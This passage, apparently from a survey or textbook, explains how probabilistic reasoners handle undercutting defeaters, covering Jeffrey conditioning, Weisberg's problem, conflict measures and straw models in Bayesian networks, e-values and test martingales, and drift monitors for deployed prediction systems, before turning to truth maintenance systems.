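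The Fermat objection is stronger for reasoners with limited time, whose computational problems Verheij sets aside. A background exception is much like Fermat's theorem before Wiles proved it, in that an ideal probability would take account of it but the reasoner has not found it yet. Pollock's rules are at least quick to apply, since finding the smallest of twenty numbers takes almost no work.

Pollock himself relied on probabilities where plain belief would lead to bad decisions. In *Justification and Defeat* he considered a lottery with a million one-dollar tickets and a prize of a billion dollars. Someone who believed that their ticket would lose would refuse to buy it. But the expected prize is $1,000 per ticket, so buying is sensible. Pollock concluded that people should not believe outright that any particular ticket will lose.

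Verheij defines the strength of an argument as the probability of its conclusion given its premises. New circumstances defeat the argument only if they reduce this strength to 0 or cannot occur together with the premises. If they can occur together, the defeater both breaks the connection between premises and conclusion and supports the opposite conclusion, so it is both undercutting and rebutting. By this strict standard the trick light is not a defeater, because the probability that the cube is red is still 0.5. Verheij's framework can still represent the drop from 0.95 to 0.5 as a loss of strength, but the graded definitions are needed to separate pure undercutters from rebutters.

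### Jeffrey's rule

Sabeen's calculation was straightforward because she was certain that the cube looked red and her model included both its appearance and the lighting. But people often change their probabilities without being certain of anything they could put into words. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of someone who glimpses a patch of colour in dim light and comes to think it is twice as likely to be green as blue.

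His rule for such cases, *Jeffrey conditioning*, starts from a set of possibilities B₁, B₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience gives each of them a new probability, and the rule works out the new probability of any other statement A:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B₁) P_new(B₁) + P_old(A | B₂) P_new(B₂) + …

Suppose a shop keeps 20% of its green cloth and 60% of its blue cloth in the basement. After glimpsing a piece of cloth, a customer thinks it is green with probability 0.7 and blue with probability 0.3. The probability that it came from the basement is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32. If the customer becomes certain of one colour, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning.

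The rule never changes the probability of A given one of the Bs. To see why, apply it to the statement "A and B₁". This is impossible if any other B is true, so all the terms except the first are 0:

P_new(A and B₁) = P_old(A | B₁) P_new(B₁).

Dividing both sides by P_new(B₁) gives P_new(A | B₁) = P_old(A | B₁), a property called *rigidity*. It means that the customer's glimpse changes the probability that the cloth is green but not the share of green cloth that is in the basement.

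Rigidity has an awkward consequence. Suppose A was independent of the Bs beforehand, so that P_old(A | Bᵢ) = P_old(A) for each of them. The rule then gives

P_new(A) = P_old(A) × [P_new(B₁) + P_new(B₂) + …] = P_old(A),

because the new probabilities of the Bs add up to 1. By rigidity, P_new(A | Bᵢ) is also still equal to P_old(A). A is therefore independent of the Bs afterwards too, and learning A later cannot change the probability of any of them.

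### Weisberg's problem

Weisberg shows in *Commutativity or Holism?* that this conflicts with undercutting. Suppose Sabeen represents her glance at the cube as a change in the probability of its colour alone. Red goes from 0.5 to 0.95 and green from 0.5 to 0.05. Before she looked, the lighting was independent of the colour, since trick lights are equally common in rooms with red cubes and rooms with green ones. By the proof above, it is still independent after she looks. When she discovers the trick light and conditions on it, the probability of red therefore stays at 0.95, although it should return to 0.5.

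Sabeen could try to avoid this by letting her beliefs about the lighting determine how much she changes her probability when she looks. She stays at 0.5 if she already knows about the trick light, and moves to 0.95 if she thinks the light is probably normal. This fits *holism*, the view that the significance of an experience depends on background beliefs. But the order of events now matters. She ends at 0.5 if she discovers the light before she looks, but at 0.95 if she discovers it afterwards, even though her evidence is the same. Weisberg's dilemma is that neither ordinary nor Jeffrey conditioning can both respect holism and give the same answer whatever the order.

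Conditioning the table on "the cube looks red" gives the right answer in either order, but Gallow objects that the same problem then arises for that statement. Sabeen might later learn that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. Before she looked, whether she had been drugged was independent of whether the cube would look red. Once she has conditioned on its looking red, that statement has probability 1, and learning about the drug cannot lower it. She could condition instead on "the cube appeared to look red", but evidence of another drug could undercut that too.

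How serious this is depends on whether people can be wrong about how things look to them, which some philosophers deny. The point about certainty applies much more widely. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, considers a scientist who conditions on the result of an experiment and later learns that a laboratory assistant misreported it. If the result has probability 1, ordinary conditioning can never lower it, however strong the later evidence. Rescorla proposes an extension, based on Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, that can lower a probability of 1 when the reasoner learns something that previously had probability 0. The usual formula would then require dividing by 0, so the reasoner has to supply the extra conditional probabilities separately. Rescorla acknowledges that the method does not cover some kinds of defeat.

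The scientist could also avoid the trap by conditioning on the fact that the assistant reported a particular result. The result itself would then have a high probability, which evidence of a mistake could lower.

### Replies to Weisberg

Most of the replies accept the proof but deny that Sabeen should have put only the colour into the rule. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg used a set of possibilities for which rigidity plainly fails, and that Jeffrey's rule handles later defeaters correctly when the set is suitable. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also rejects Weisberg's conclusion and notes that the rule would be severely limited in range if it could not handle evidence that might later be undercut.

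Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, asks what it would mean for an experience to change only the probability of a colour. In Huber's example, Sophia looks at a sock and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If none of her other beliefs change, she has no idea whether sight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality made her more confident. Learning about the lighting then gives her no reason to lower her confidence, so she should stay at 0.9. We expect her to return to 0.1 because we know that she looked at the sock, but that fact is not in the model. Even a slight hunch about the cause would belong in the input.

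Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, shows how to put it there. The possibilities that experience changes should be combinations of the claim and whatever might undercut it. For Sabeen there are four:

| | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red cube | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Normal light, green cube | 0.45 | 0 |
| Trick light, red cube | 0.05 | 0.05 |
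| Trick light, green cube | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability of red is now 0.95, but 0.5 given a trick light. Rigidity still holds for the four combinations of colour and lighting but not for "red" alone, so colour and lighting can become dependent.

Weisberg anticipated this solution and accepted that it gives the right numbers. He objects that the inputs would become very complicated, because every possible undercutter needs a place in them. With ten yes-or-no undercutters and one claim, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. He also objects that the reasoner has to work out how the lighting affects the significance of the experience before applying the rule, although an updating rule is supposed to do this. Miller replies that no version of Jeffrey's rule starts from raw experience. Someone always has to decide which probabilities an experience should change and by how much, even if the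 only input is a colour.

The reply saves Jeffrey's rule but makes it less useful, because the rule did not produce the last column of Miller's table. The table is correct, but a reasoner who filled in that column wrongly, for instance by raising the probability of a red cube under the trick light, would later get a wrong answer, and the rule would not prevent the mistake.

Gallow tries to bring more of this work inside the rule. On his account, Sabeen's experience gives her different evidence depending on the lighting. If the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour. She should therefore condition on the appropriate evidence within each case, then average the results using her existing probabilities for the lighting:

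P_new(red) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

When she discovers the trick light, only the second case remains, and the probability of red is 0.5.

This differs from learning the statement "if the light is normal, the cube is red", which Gallow thinks Wagner's treatment suggests. That statement rules out only a green cube in normal light, which had probability 0.45. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.55 raises the probability of the trick light from 0.10 to 0.18. But the cube looking red is no evidence of a trick light, because it was equally likely to look red in either light. If the cube had looked green, the corresponding statement would also have raised the probability of the trick light to 0.18. If Sabeen updated this way, she would know in advance that looking would make her trust the lighting less, whatever she saw. Someone could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if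 the light is normal, then buy it back for $90 after she had looked, and she would lose $9 whichever colour she saw.

Gallow's basic rule never changes the probabilities for the lighting, even when it should. If the trick light shows red twice as often as green, a cube that looks red should raise the probability of a trick light from 0.10 to about 0.13. Gallow adds a correction that compares how well each hypothesis about the lighting predicted the evidence common to both, here that the cube looks red. The basic rule can also give different answers depending on the order of the evidence. To avoid this, Sabeen has to keep her original probabilities and all her evidence, and apply the rule to everything at once.

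Huber shows that both of Gallow's rules are instances of Jeffrey's rule with a particular choice of input. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* reaches the same conclusion and adds that Gallow's basic rule is itself rigid. The paper also acknowledges one apparent advantage of Gallow's approach. Once someone has matched each hypothesis about the lighting with its evidence, Gallow's rule calculates the new probabilities, while Jeffrey's rule needs them as inputs.

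### Knowing what a belief is based on

Huber's argument raises the question, which philosophers also discuss without probabilities, of whether an undercutter can affect someone who has no view about why they hold a belief. Scott Sturgeon has argued that it cannot. On his view, a rebutting defeater works by itself, but an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the original belief is based on. Albert Casullo has defended Pollock against this challenge.

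The case for Sturgeon's view is easiest to see when the basis is uncertain. Suppose Sabeen remembers that the cube is red and gives this a probability of 0.95, but has forgotten whether she saw it or heard about it from an equally reliable friend. Then she learns that the room had a trick light. If she saw the cube, her probability should fall to 0.5. If the friend told her and had some other way of knowing, it should stay at 0.95. If she thinks the two equally likely, it should be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.73, so the effect of the defeater depends on what she believes about the basis.

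But this does not show that everyone needs such a belief. A young child might stop trusting the colours in a room on learning that the lamp is odd, without ever having thought "I believe this because I saw it". The child's reasoning could be sensitive to the basis without the child having a belief about it. Whether this counts as having a "view" about the basis is partly a matter of definition, but a probability model has to represent the connection somehow either way. Some defenders of Bayesian updating accept this and argue that Weisberg's problem disappears once the model includes people's beliefs about their own beliefs.

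The designer of a computer program can decide the matter by recording where each probability came from. The grounds and warrant slots in Laskey's program hold part of this information.

### Undercutters that the model leaves out

All these solutions require the model to connect the evidence, the conclusion and the lighting. A program with no variable for the lighting cannot condition on the presence of a trick light. Adding the variable afterwards is not enough if the program has deleted the evidence. Suppose a navigation program uses a sensor reading to raise the probability that a ship is in a certain channel from 0.5 to 0.95, then deletes the reading. The program later receives a report that ice had covered the sensor. A programmer adds a variable for ice and correctly makes it independent of the ship's position, since ice is equally common inside and outside the channel. The program therefore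 still gives 0.95 after conditioning on the ice.

To get the right answer, the program has to go back to the reading and work out how strong the evidence was with ice on the sensor. It doesn't always need to have kept everything to do this. The move from 0.5 to 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If the program has stored that ratio and the sensor it came from, it can remove the reading's effect by dividing the current odds of 19 to 1 by 19, which returns the probability to 0.5. This works even if other evidence has arrived since, as long as that evidence was independent of the reading both when the ship was in the channel and when it wasn't. If two sensors share a power supply, their readings may not be independent, in which case the program would have to recalculate from the original model.

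A catch-all can provide some protection against unforeseen exceptions. Sabeen might not have thought of trick lights but might have allowed a probability of 0.1 that something had made the cube's appearance worthless as evidence. When the trick light turned up, she could treat it as a case of this and return to 0.5. The catch-all gives the right answer only for exceptions that make the appearance worthless. If the light turned out to swap red and green, a cube that looked red would certainly be green, and the correct probability that it was red would be 0. For an exception she could not yet describe, she would also have to change the set of possibilities in her model.

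## Noticing that an assumption has failed

In the examples so far, someone finds out about the trick light or the ice on the sensor and then revises a probability. Often, though, nobody reports the exception, and the only sign of it is that the evidence fits the model badly. To notice this, a program needs a measure of bad fit that it can calculate without first building a better model.

### Improbable compared with what?

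A useful measure has to compare the observed result with something else. A low probability is not enough to show that an assumption has failed, since even the most likely sequence of ten tosses of the coin weighted towards heads has a probability of only 0.35.

Habbema's *surprise index*, from a 1976 paper on medical diagnosis, adds up the probabilities of all possible results that are no more probable than the observed one. For a particular sequence with three tails, these are all the sequences with three or more tails, and their probabilities add up to 7%.

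In the 1990 paper, Laskey instead proposed dividing the probability of the data by its expected value. The expected value is the average probability of a result, weighted by how likely each result is, so it equals the sum of the squared probabilities. For ten tosses of the coin, it is (0.9² + 0.1²)¹⁰, or about 0.14.

| Tails in ten tosses | Probability of the exact sequence | Surprise index | Ratio to expected probability |
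|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 65% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 26% | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.00048 | 7.0% | 0.0035 |
| 4 | 0.000053 | 1.3% | 0.00039 |

According to Jensen and colleagues, Habbema thought a realistic threshold would lie between 1% and 10%. At 5%, four tails would raise an alarm and three would not. The index is easy to interpret, but it requires the probability of every possible result, and the number of possible results doubles with each yes-or-no finding. It also misses some striking patterns, such as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. All sequences of ten tosses are equally probable, so the index is 100% for every one.

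The ratio has no natural threshold. One tail is the most likely number in ten tosses, yet a sequence with one tail has a ratio of only 0.28. In a hundred tosses, a sequence with exactly ten tails has a ratio of about three in a million, although ten is the number the model predicts. These ratios are low because a few very probable sequences dominate the average, and the problem gets worse as the evidence grows. By 1991 Laskey had concluded that both measures would take too much computation for the networks then in common use.

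### Conflict between findings

Jensen and colleagues found a cheaper comparison. Findings that come from the same cause should tend to occur together, so they should be more probable jointly than they would be if they had nothing to do with one another. The *conflict measure* tests this:

conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y)].

The conflict measure is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the findings would have together if they were independent, divided by their joint probability in the network. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A positive value is a possible sign of conflict.

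Mr Holmes, who has the burglar alarm, also has a seismometer that should respond to an earthquake or to someone walking around the house. One afternoon his neighbour calls to say that the alarm has gone off, but the seismometer shows no vibrations. Conditioning on both findings does not reveal a problem, because it just produces new probabilities for burglary and earthquake. The conflict measure is 4.5 bits, which means the findings would be about 23 times as probable if they were unrelated as they are under the model. The surprise index for the same pair is 3%, which would indicate a problem at some of Habbema's thresholds but not at others.

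The measure adds almost nothing to HUGIN's computing time, since the program already has the findings' separate probabilities and gets their joint probability as a by-product of conditioning. Conflict is also additive, so the total for five findings is the conflict within a group of three, plus the conflict within the other two, plus the conflict between the groups.

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on the part of MUNIN that covers a thumb muscle. Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, gave them what was meant to be a complete set of normal findings. The conflict was 23.3, and they traced it to one part of the network by breaking it down. Andreassen then realised that he had given an amplitude of 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5. Typical findings for a muscle disease gave large negative values, as expected. When the team combined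 a healthy patient's findings with the assumption of that disease, the disease was compatible with a couple of the findings but conflicted with the whole set.

The measure cannot detect a single odd finding. With only one finding, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the conflict is 0 however improbable the finding is.

Jensen and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know how to interpret a particular positive value. They had assumed that a correct model would normally give negative ones, and Laskey constructed a counterexample. Two findings, x and y, can each take three values, with these joint probabilities:

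| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1125 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 |
| x₂ | 0.1125 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 |
| x₃ | 0.1100 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |

The probabilities of x₁ and y₂ are both 0.3325, and their product is 0.1106, slightly more than their joint probability of 0.1100. The product exceeds the joint probability in all five cells that contain 0.1100, so conflict is positive 55% of the time even if the model is exactly right.

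The counterexample shows that not every positive value should be treated as a warning, but the conflict in that example never exceeds 0.029 bits. Laskey also points out that the average conflict under a correct model is never positive, because it equals minus the *relative entropy* between the model and its independent version. Relative entropy measures how much the two differ and is never negative.

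### The straw-model theorem

The independence model is one example of a *straw model*, a cheap alternative that nobody has to believe. Let Pₛ(e) be the probability that a straw model gives to the evidence e, and Pₐ(e) the probability from the model in use. Laskey defines the *index of surprise* as

c = log₂ [Pₛ(e) / Pₐ(e)].

When the straw model is the independence model, this is the conflict measure. By Laskey's theorem, if the model in use is correct and the straw model was chosen before seeing the evidence, the probability that c exceeds K is less than 2⁻ᴷ.

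The proof takes only a few lines. Collect all the possible sets of findings for which c exceeds K, which means that

Pₛ(e) > 2ᴷ × Pₐ(e).

Let π be their total probability under the model in use. If the collection is empty, π is 0 and the theorem holds. Otherwise, we sum both sides over the collection. The left side is at most 1, because the straw model's probabilities for all possible findings add to 1. The right side is 2ᴷ × π. So 2ᴷ × π is less than 1, and π is less than 2⁻ᴷ.

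The theorem gives the conflict values a scale:

| Case | Conflict (bits) | Independence model fits better by a factor of | Limit on how often a correct model exceeds this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskey's counterexample, at most | 0.029 | 1.02 | 98% |
| Prescilla's missing necklace and the co-worker's testimony | 0.84 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Holmes's alarm and seismometer | 4.5 | 23 | 4.4% |
| MUNIN with the wrong amplitude | 23.3 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

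The second row uses the numbers invented earlier for Prescilla. In Laskey's story, Prescilla notices high conflict, but these numbers give only mild conflict, so a program with a sensible threshold would not have started looking for other suspects.

Holmes's 4.4% is not the probability that his model is right, which he would have to calculate with the odds formula from the mixture model. If he gave his assumptions a 1% chance of failing, and the independence model happened to predict the evidence as well as the true alternative, the chance of failure would rise to about 19%. By the same calculation, failure is practically certain for MUNIN.

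The limit also applies to one comparison at a time. If a program computes 20 local conflicts and reports the largest, that conflict could exceed 4.5 bits up to 88% of the time even when the model is correct. The chance of it exceeding 23.3 bits would still be at most about two in a million.

The theorem holds only if the straw model is chosen in advance. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, someone can write down a model that predicts exactly that sequence, and it will beat the fair-coin model by 100 bits. Laskey calls this a "20-20 hindsight" model. The theorem fails for it because each possible sequence has its own hindsight model, and the probabilities these models assign to their own sequences add up to far more than 1. If someone picks the best of m models after seeing the data, the limit on the probability of a K-bit win becomes m × 2⁻ᴷ. The coin has 2¹⁰⁰ possible hindsight models, so the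 limit for a 100-bit win is 1.

### Choosing a straw model

The theorem protects against false alarms, but a straw model can satisfy it and still be useless. For example, a copy of the model in use would always score 0, so it could never reveal a failed assumption. Laskey advises considering how the model's predictions would go wrong if its assumptions failed, then building a simple straw model that reflects those errors.

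One candidate for the straw model is the shortcut of treating an exception as breaking the link between a variable and its causes. Suppose a pressure gauge reads high 99% of the time when the pressure is high and 1% of the time when it is normal. Other evidence puts the probability of normal pressure at 0.999, but the gauge reads high. The model in use gave that reading a probability of about 0.011. If a broken gauge reads high half the time whatever the pressure, the straw model gives the reading a probability of 0.5, which is about 46 times as high, a difference of 5.5 bits.

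Laskey shows how to get this ratio from probabilities that the network already holds. After the reading, the pressure is normal with probability 0.91 and high with probability 0.09. Weighting the ratio of straw to assessed probability in each case gives

0.91 × (0.5 / 0.01) + 0.09 × (0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 46.

In general this takes about as much work as adding the exception to the network, so Laskey suggests watching only the combinations where the straw model's probability is much higher. The result is approximate if other exceptions are also probable.

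Each straw model misses some failures. Suppose that pressure is high one time in ten, and that each of two gauges reads high 90% of the time when pressure is high and 5% of the time when it is normal. Both gauges now read high because of a fault in their shared power supply. The network makes high pressure 97% probable, and the conflict measure is −2.2, which suggests that the findings are coherent. The independence model can't detect this failure because the fault makes the findings agree. A straw model in which a shared fault makes both gauges read high half the time would make these readings about six times as probable as the network does, a difference of 2.6 bits. No straw model can detect a failure that produces exactly the findings that the network predicts, such as a disease missing from the network that produces the same findings as one included in it.

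*On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 2013) describes a program that automatically builds a different straw model. The program keeps the diseases and symptoms and removes everything else, such as age and sex. It treats the diseases as independent of one another and as possible causes of every symptom. Kim and Valtorta tested it on a fictitious network in which liver cancer mainly affects men and breast cancer mainly affects women. The findings were a positive breast examination, a positive X-ray and diabetes.

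| Model | Probability of the three findings | Surprise compared with the full network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0388 | – |
| Independence model | 0.0227 | −0.77 |
| Diseases and symptoms only | 0.0551 | 0.51 |

The new straw model gives a positive value where the independence model gives a negative one, but the value is only half a bit. By Laskey's theorem, a correct model could give a higher value up to 70% of the time. Kim and Valtorta state the theorem's upper limit as an exact probability and treat any positive value as a reason to alert the user. They also recommend testing the method on more realistic networks.

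### Rare case or failed model?

Kim and Valtorta give the example of a program that classifies geological samples from the Earth and receives one from the Moon. The sample will look improbable, but so will an unusual Earth sample that the program can handle well, so a high surprise value is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate this by adding floods to Holmes's network. A flood would set off the alarm without moving the seismometer, but its probability is only 0.001. Because floods are so rare, the conflict between the two findings is still 4.5 bits, even though the network now contains an explanation for them.

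Their solution is to treat the rare hypothesis H as one more finding and see whether the conflict disappears. From the definition of the measure,

conf(x, …, y, H) = conf(x, …, y) − log₂ [P(H | x, …, y) / P(H)].

So H can explain the conflict away if the findings raise its probability by more bits than the conflict contains. For the flood, the increase is 5.6 bits and the conflict is 4.5, which leaves a conflict of −1.1. HUGIN can monitor this ratio for every variable in the network, so users don't have to think of the explanation first.

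Passing this test doesn't make the hypothesis probable. An increase of 5.6 bits raises the probability of a flood from 0.001 to only about 0.05. Holmes then looks out of the window and sees that it is raining hard, which raises the probability to 0.84.

Laskey recommends the same step in general, which is to look for something observable that is likely if the rare hypothesis is true and unlikely otherwise. The surprise will usually fall if it turns up, and if it doesn't, a failed model becomes a more likely explanation. Laskey adds that even a rare case inside the model deserves extra attention, because the model's builders may have modelled it carelessly, or a program may have removed parts of the network that mattered only in such cases.

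### Betting against a model

Statisticians have developed a general theory of measures like Laskey's. An *e-value* for a model is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the model is correct. The standard example in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) is the ratio Pₛ(e) / Pₐ(e). Its expected value under the model in use is the sum of Pₐ(e) × Pₛ(e) / Pₐ(e), which reduces to the sum of Pₛ(e) and so cannot exceed 1. Laskey's theorem then follows from Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ of reaching 2ᴷ.

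An e-value is also the payoff of a bet, in which a ticket costs 1 and pays Pₛ(e) / Pₐ(e) once the evidence is in. Anyone who trusts the model in use should be willing to sell the ticket at that price. The more a sceptic wins by buying it, the more doubtful the model's odds look. A ticket based on the independence model would have paid 23 on Holmes's findings and 10 million on MUNIN's.

Conversely, anyone who bets against a model at fair odds has in effect chosen a straw model. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) point out that if a ticket's expected payoff under the model is exactly 1, multiplying the payoff for each outcome by the model's probability of that outcome gives numbers that add up to 1. These numbers form a probability distribution, which is the straw model, and the payoff is the ratio of that distribution to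 the model.

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so a program can guard against several kinds of failure, without choosing a winner in hindsight, by staking a tenth of its money on each of ten straw models. If one of them fits 1,000 times better than the model in use, the average is at least 100. Spreading the stake therefore loses at most 3.3 bits compared with staking everything on that model.

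### Checking after every observation

A program that monitors a model checks it repeatedly, and most statistical tests do not allow for this. A *p-value* is the probability, if the model is correct, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Habbema's index is a p-value in which "extreme" means improbable. If a researcher recalculates a p-value after every observation and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is well above 5%. Ramdas and Wang note that with many common tests, a researcher who continues long enough is certain to get a false alarm. The practice is widespread. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

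Laskey's theorem also covers only a single check. Adding up the limits for 100 checks at 4.5 bits each gives 440%, and a limit above 100% rules nothing out.

For likelihood ratios, a stronger result makes this correction unnecessary. Suppose a sceptic starts with 1 and bets everything on each new finding, so that the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

Pₛ(new finding | earlier findings) / Pₐ(new finding | earlier findings).

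If the model is correct, each bet is fair or unfavourable to the sceptic, so the sceptic's expected wealth never rises above 1. When every bet is exactly fair, the record of the sceptic's wealth is called a *test martingale*. Under a correct model, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 2ᴷ is at most 2⁻ᴷ, however long the betting continues (*Ville's inequality*).

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches 2ᴷ. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the sceptic reaches 2ᴷ with probability π, the expected wealth is at least 2ᴷ × π, so π is at most 2⁻ᴷ. Holmes could therefore recalculate the conflict after every finding and the 4.4% limit would still hold, as long as he chooses what to look at next using only what he has already seen.

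Ramdas and Wang compare the two kinds of test on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to keep both error rates at 5%. A sequential test stops when one hypothesis fits the results 20 times as well as the other, and needs about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

Higher thresholds slow detection. Each toss of the biased coin adds about 0.029 bits on average, so cutting the limit on false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, which requires an extra 3.3 bits, takes about 114 more tosses. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is possible if the user decides in advance how long to monitor, though monitoring beyond that point may lose the protection against false alarms. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that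 Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the later experiment or the betting strategy along the way.

### Predictive checks

Bayesian statisticians often use a *posterior predictive check* instead. They fit the model to the data, simulate new data sets from the fitted model, and see whether some feature of the real data would be unusual in the simulated sets. This needs no straw model, but the statistician has to choose which feature to check.

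Suppose a model treats tosses of a coin as independent and considers every possible bias equally likely beforehand. The data are five heads followed by five tails. Checking the number of heads reveals no problem, since 59% of data sets simulated from the fitted model have at least five. Ten heads would also have passed, because a model fitted to them would produce ten heads again 52% of the time. The check uses the same data to fit and test the model, and fitting has already adjusted the estimated bias to match the number of heads. Checking the number of switches between heads and tails suggests that the tosses were not independent, since only 4.6% of simulated data sets have one or none.

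A straw model has to assign probabilities to all the data in advance, whereas a predictive check can test one feature without a precisely specified alternative, which makes it useful for exploring a model's weaknesses. But the check produces a p-value, or something close to one, so repeating it after every observation raises the false-alarm rate.

Predictive checks and Habbema's index both depend on results that did not occur. This appears to violate the *likelihood principle*, under which only the probability of the actual data should affect a conclusion. Laskey replies that the principle applies to an agent's true model, while these methods test whether an approximation is still good enough.

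An example from Ramdas and Wang shows why the difference matters in practice. A scientist receives the results of eight coin tosses. Seven are heads, including the last five. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to continue until five heads in a row. Under either plan, a straw model with an 80% chance of heads makes these results about 11 times as probable as a fair coin does.

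### Monitoring deployed models

Many machine-learning systems give no probability for a whole set of inputs, so there is no Pₐ(e) to put into a ratio. *Conformal test martingales* use bets on ranks instead. The monitor scores each new case for strangeness, for example by the size of the system's prediction error, and calculates the proportion p of reference cases that are at least as strange. If the new and old cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, every value of p is equally likely. A sceptic who expects strange cases can place a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. A very strange case with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49, and a very ordinary one with p = 0.99 multiplies it by 0.51.

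A monitor like this can raise alarms about harmless changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions should still be good if the hospital starts to see more young adults, but they may fail if the patients are much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe is especially dangerous to children. Their method adjusts for mild changes in the patients by giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much to adjust for. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

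The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms on medical-spending data with a harmless shift, and WATCH did not. After harmful changes in three data sets, both methods detected the problem after about 115 to 192 cases on average. A method that tracked the system's errors directly took 475 to 813 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. Prinster and colleagues left a necessary assumption out of the main theorem in the first four versions of their paper. They have since added it, with a counterexample of three observations, and say their practical results are unaffected.

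Later work addresses particular weaknesses. If a monitor adds each new case to its reference sample, unusual cases soon make other unusual cases look normal, so *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps the sample fixed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether the model's scores match which loans defaulted, so a recession that raises defaults generally should not trigger it. Lenders and regulators may also wait a long time for true outcomes, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers how to judge a system in the meantime without costly responses to harmless shifts.

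These guarantees also rest on assumptions, such as the exchangeability of the scores. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports a test in which a conformal martingale monitored a filter that corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. If the scores had been exchangeable, no more than about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data would have raised an alarm on average, but all 135 did. The software was not at fault, because the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that were exchangeable.

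Successive forecasts each covered 96 steps and overlapped in 95 of them, so neighbouring scores depended on each other. The filter's adjustments also contributed to this dependence. When Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised alarms. The alarms were correct in the sense that the scores were not exchangeable, but they did not mean that the forecasts had become worse.

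The automatic response did more harm than the alarms. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster and partly reset its uncertainty estimates. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the error to about 12 times that of an unmonitored filter. With two of the three forecasting models, the system broke down completely in all six runs on uncontaminated data, which further tests traced to the reset. A simpler rule, which only limited the influence of isolated extreme values, gave most of the benefit. Han and Qu recommend that anyone reporting such a guarantee also report how often the monitor raises alarms on clean data, and test the deployed version on data that satisfy its assumption.

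## Finding the failed assumption and revising the model

An alarm shows that a model fits the evidence badly, but not which assumption failed. Han and Qu's filter responded to every alarm in the same way. A better method has to find the failed assumption before it changes anything.

A hot-water tank has a heater switch and a thermometer. The switch is on half the time. The water is hot 99.9% of the time when the switch is on and cold 99.9% of the time when it is off, and the thermometer is right 99.9% of the time. This morning the switch is on and the thermometer reads cold. The conflict measure is 8.0 bits. If the model were correct, the measure would reach that level at most about once in 250 times. The heating element may have burnt out or the thermometer may be faulty, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

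### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

In 1979 Jon Doyle published a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records why it believes each statement. Every statement has a support list with two parts, an *in-list* and an *out-list*. The program believes the statement if it believes everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. For the tank, the lists might be:

| Statement | In-list | Out-list |
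|---|---|---|
| The water is hot | The switch is on | The element has burnt out |
| The water is cold | The thermometer reads cold | The thermometer is faulty |

The program has no reason to believe either statement on the out-lists, so it concludes that the water is both hot and cold. This contradiction starts *dependency-directed backtracking*, in which the program follows the support lists back to the assumptions behind the contradiction, that the element has not burnt out and that the thermometer is not faulty. It gives up one of them by accepting the matching out-list statement, for example that the element has burnt out. "The water is hot" then loses its support, as does anything that depended on it, such as the belief that someone can have a bath. Unrelated beliefs don't change.

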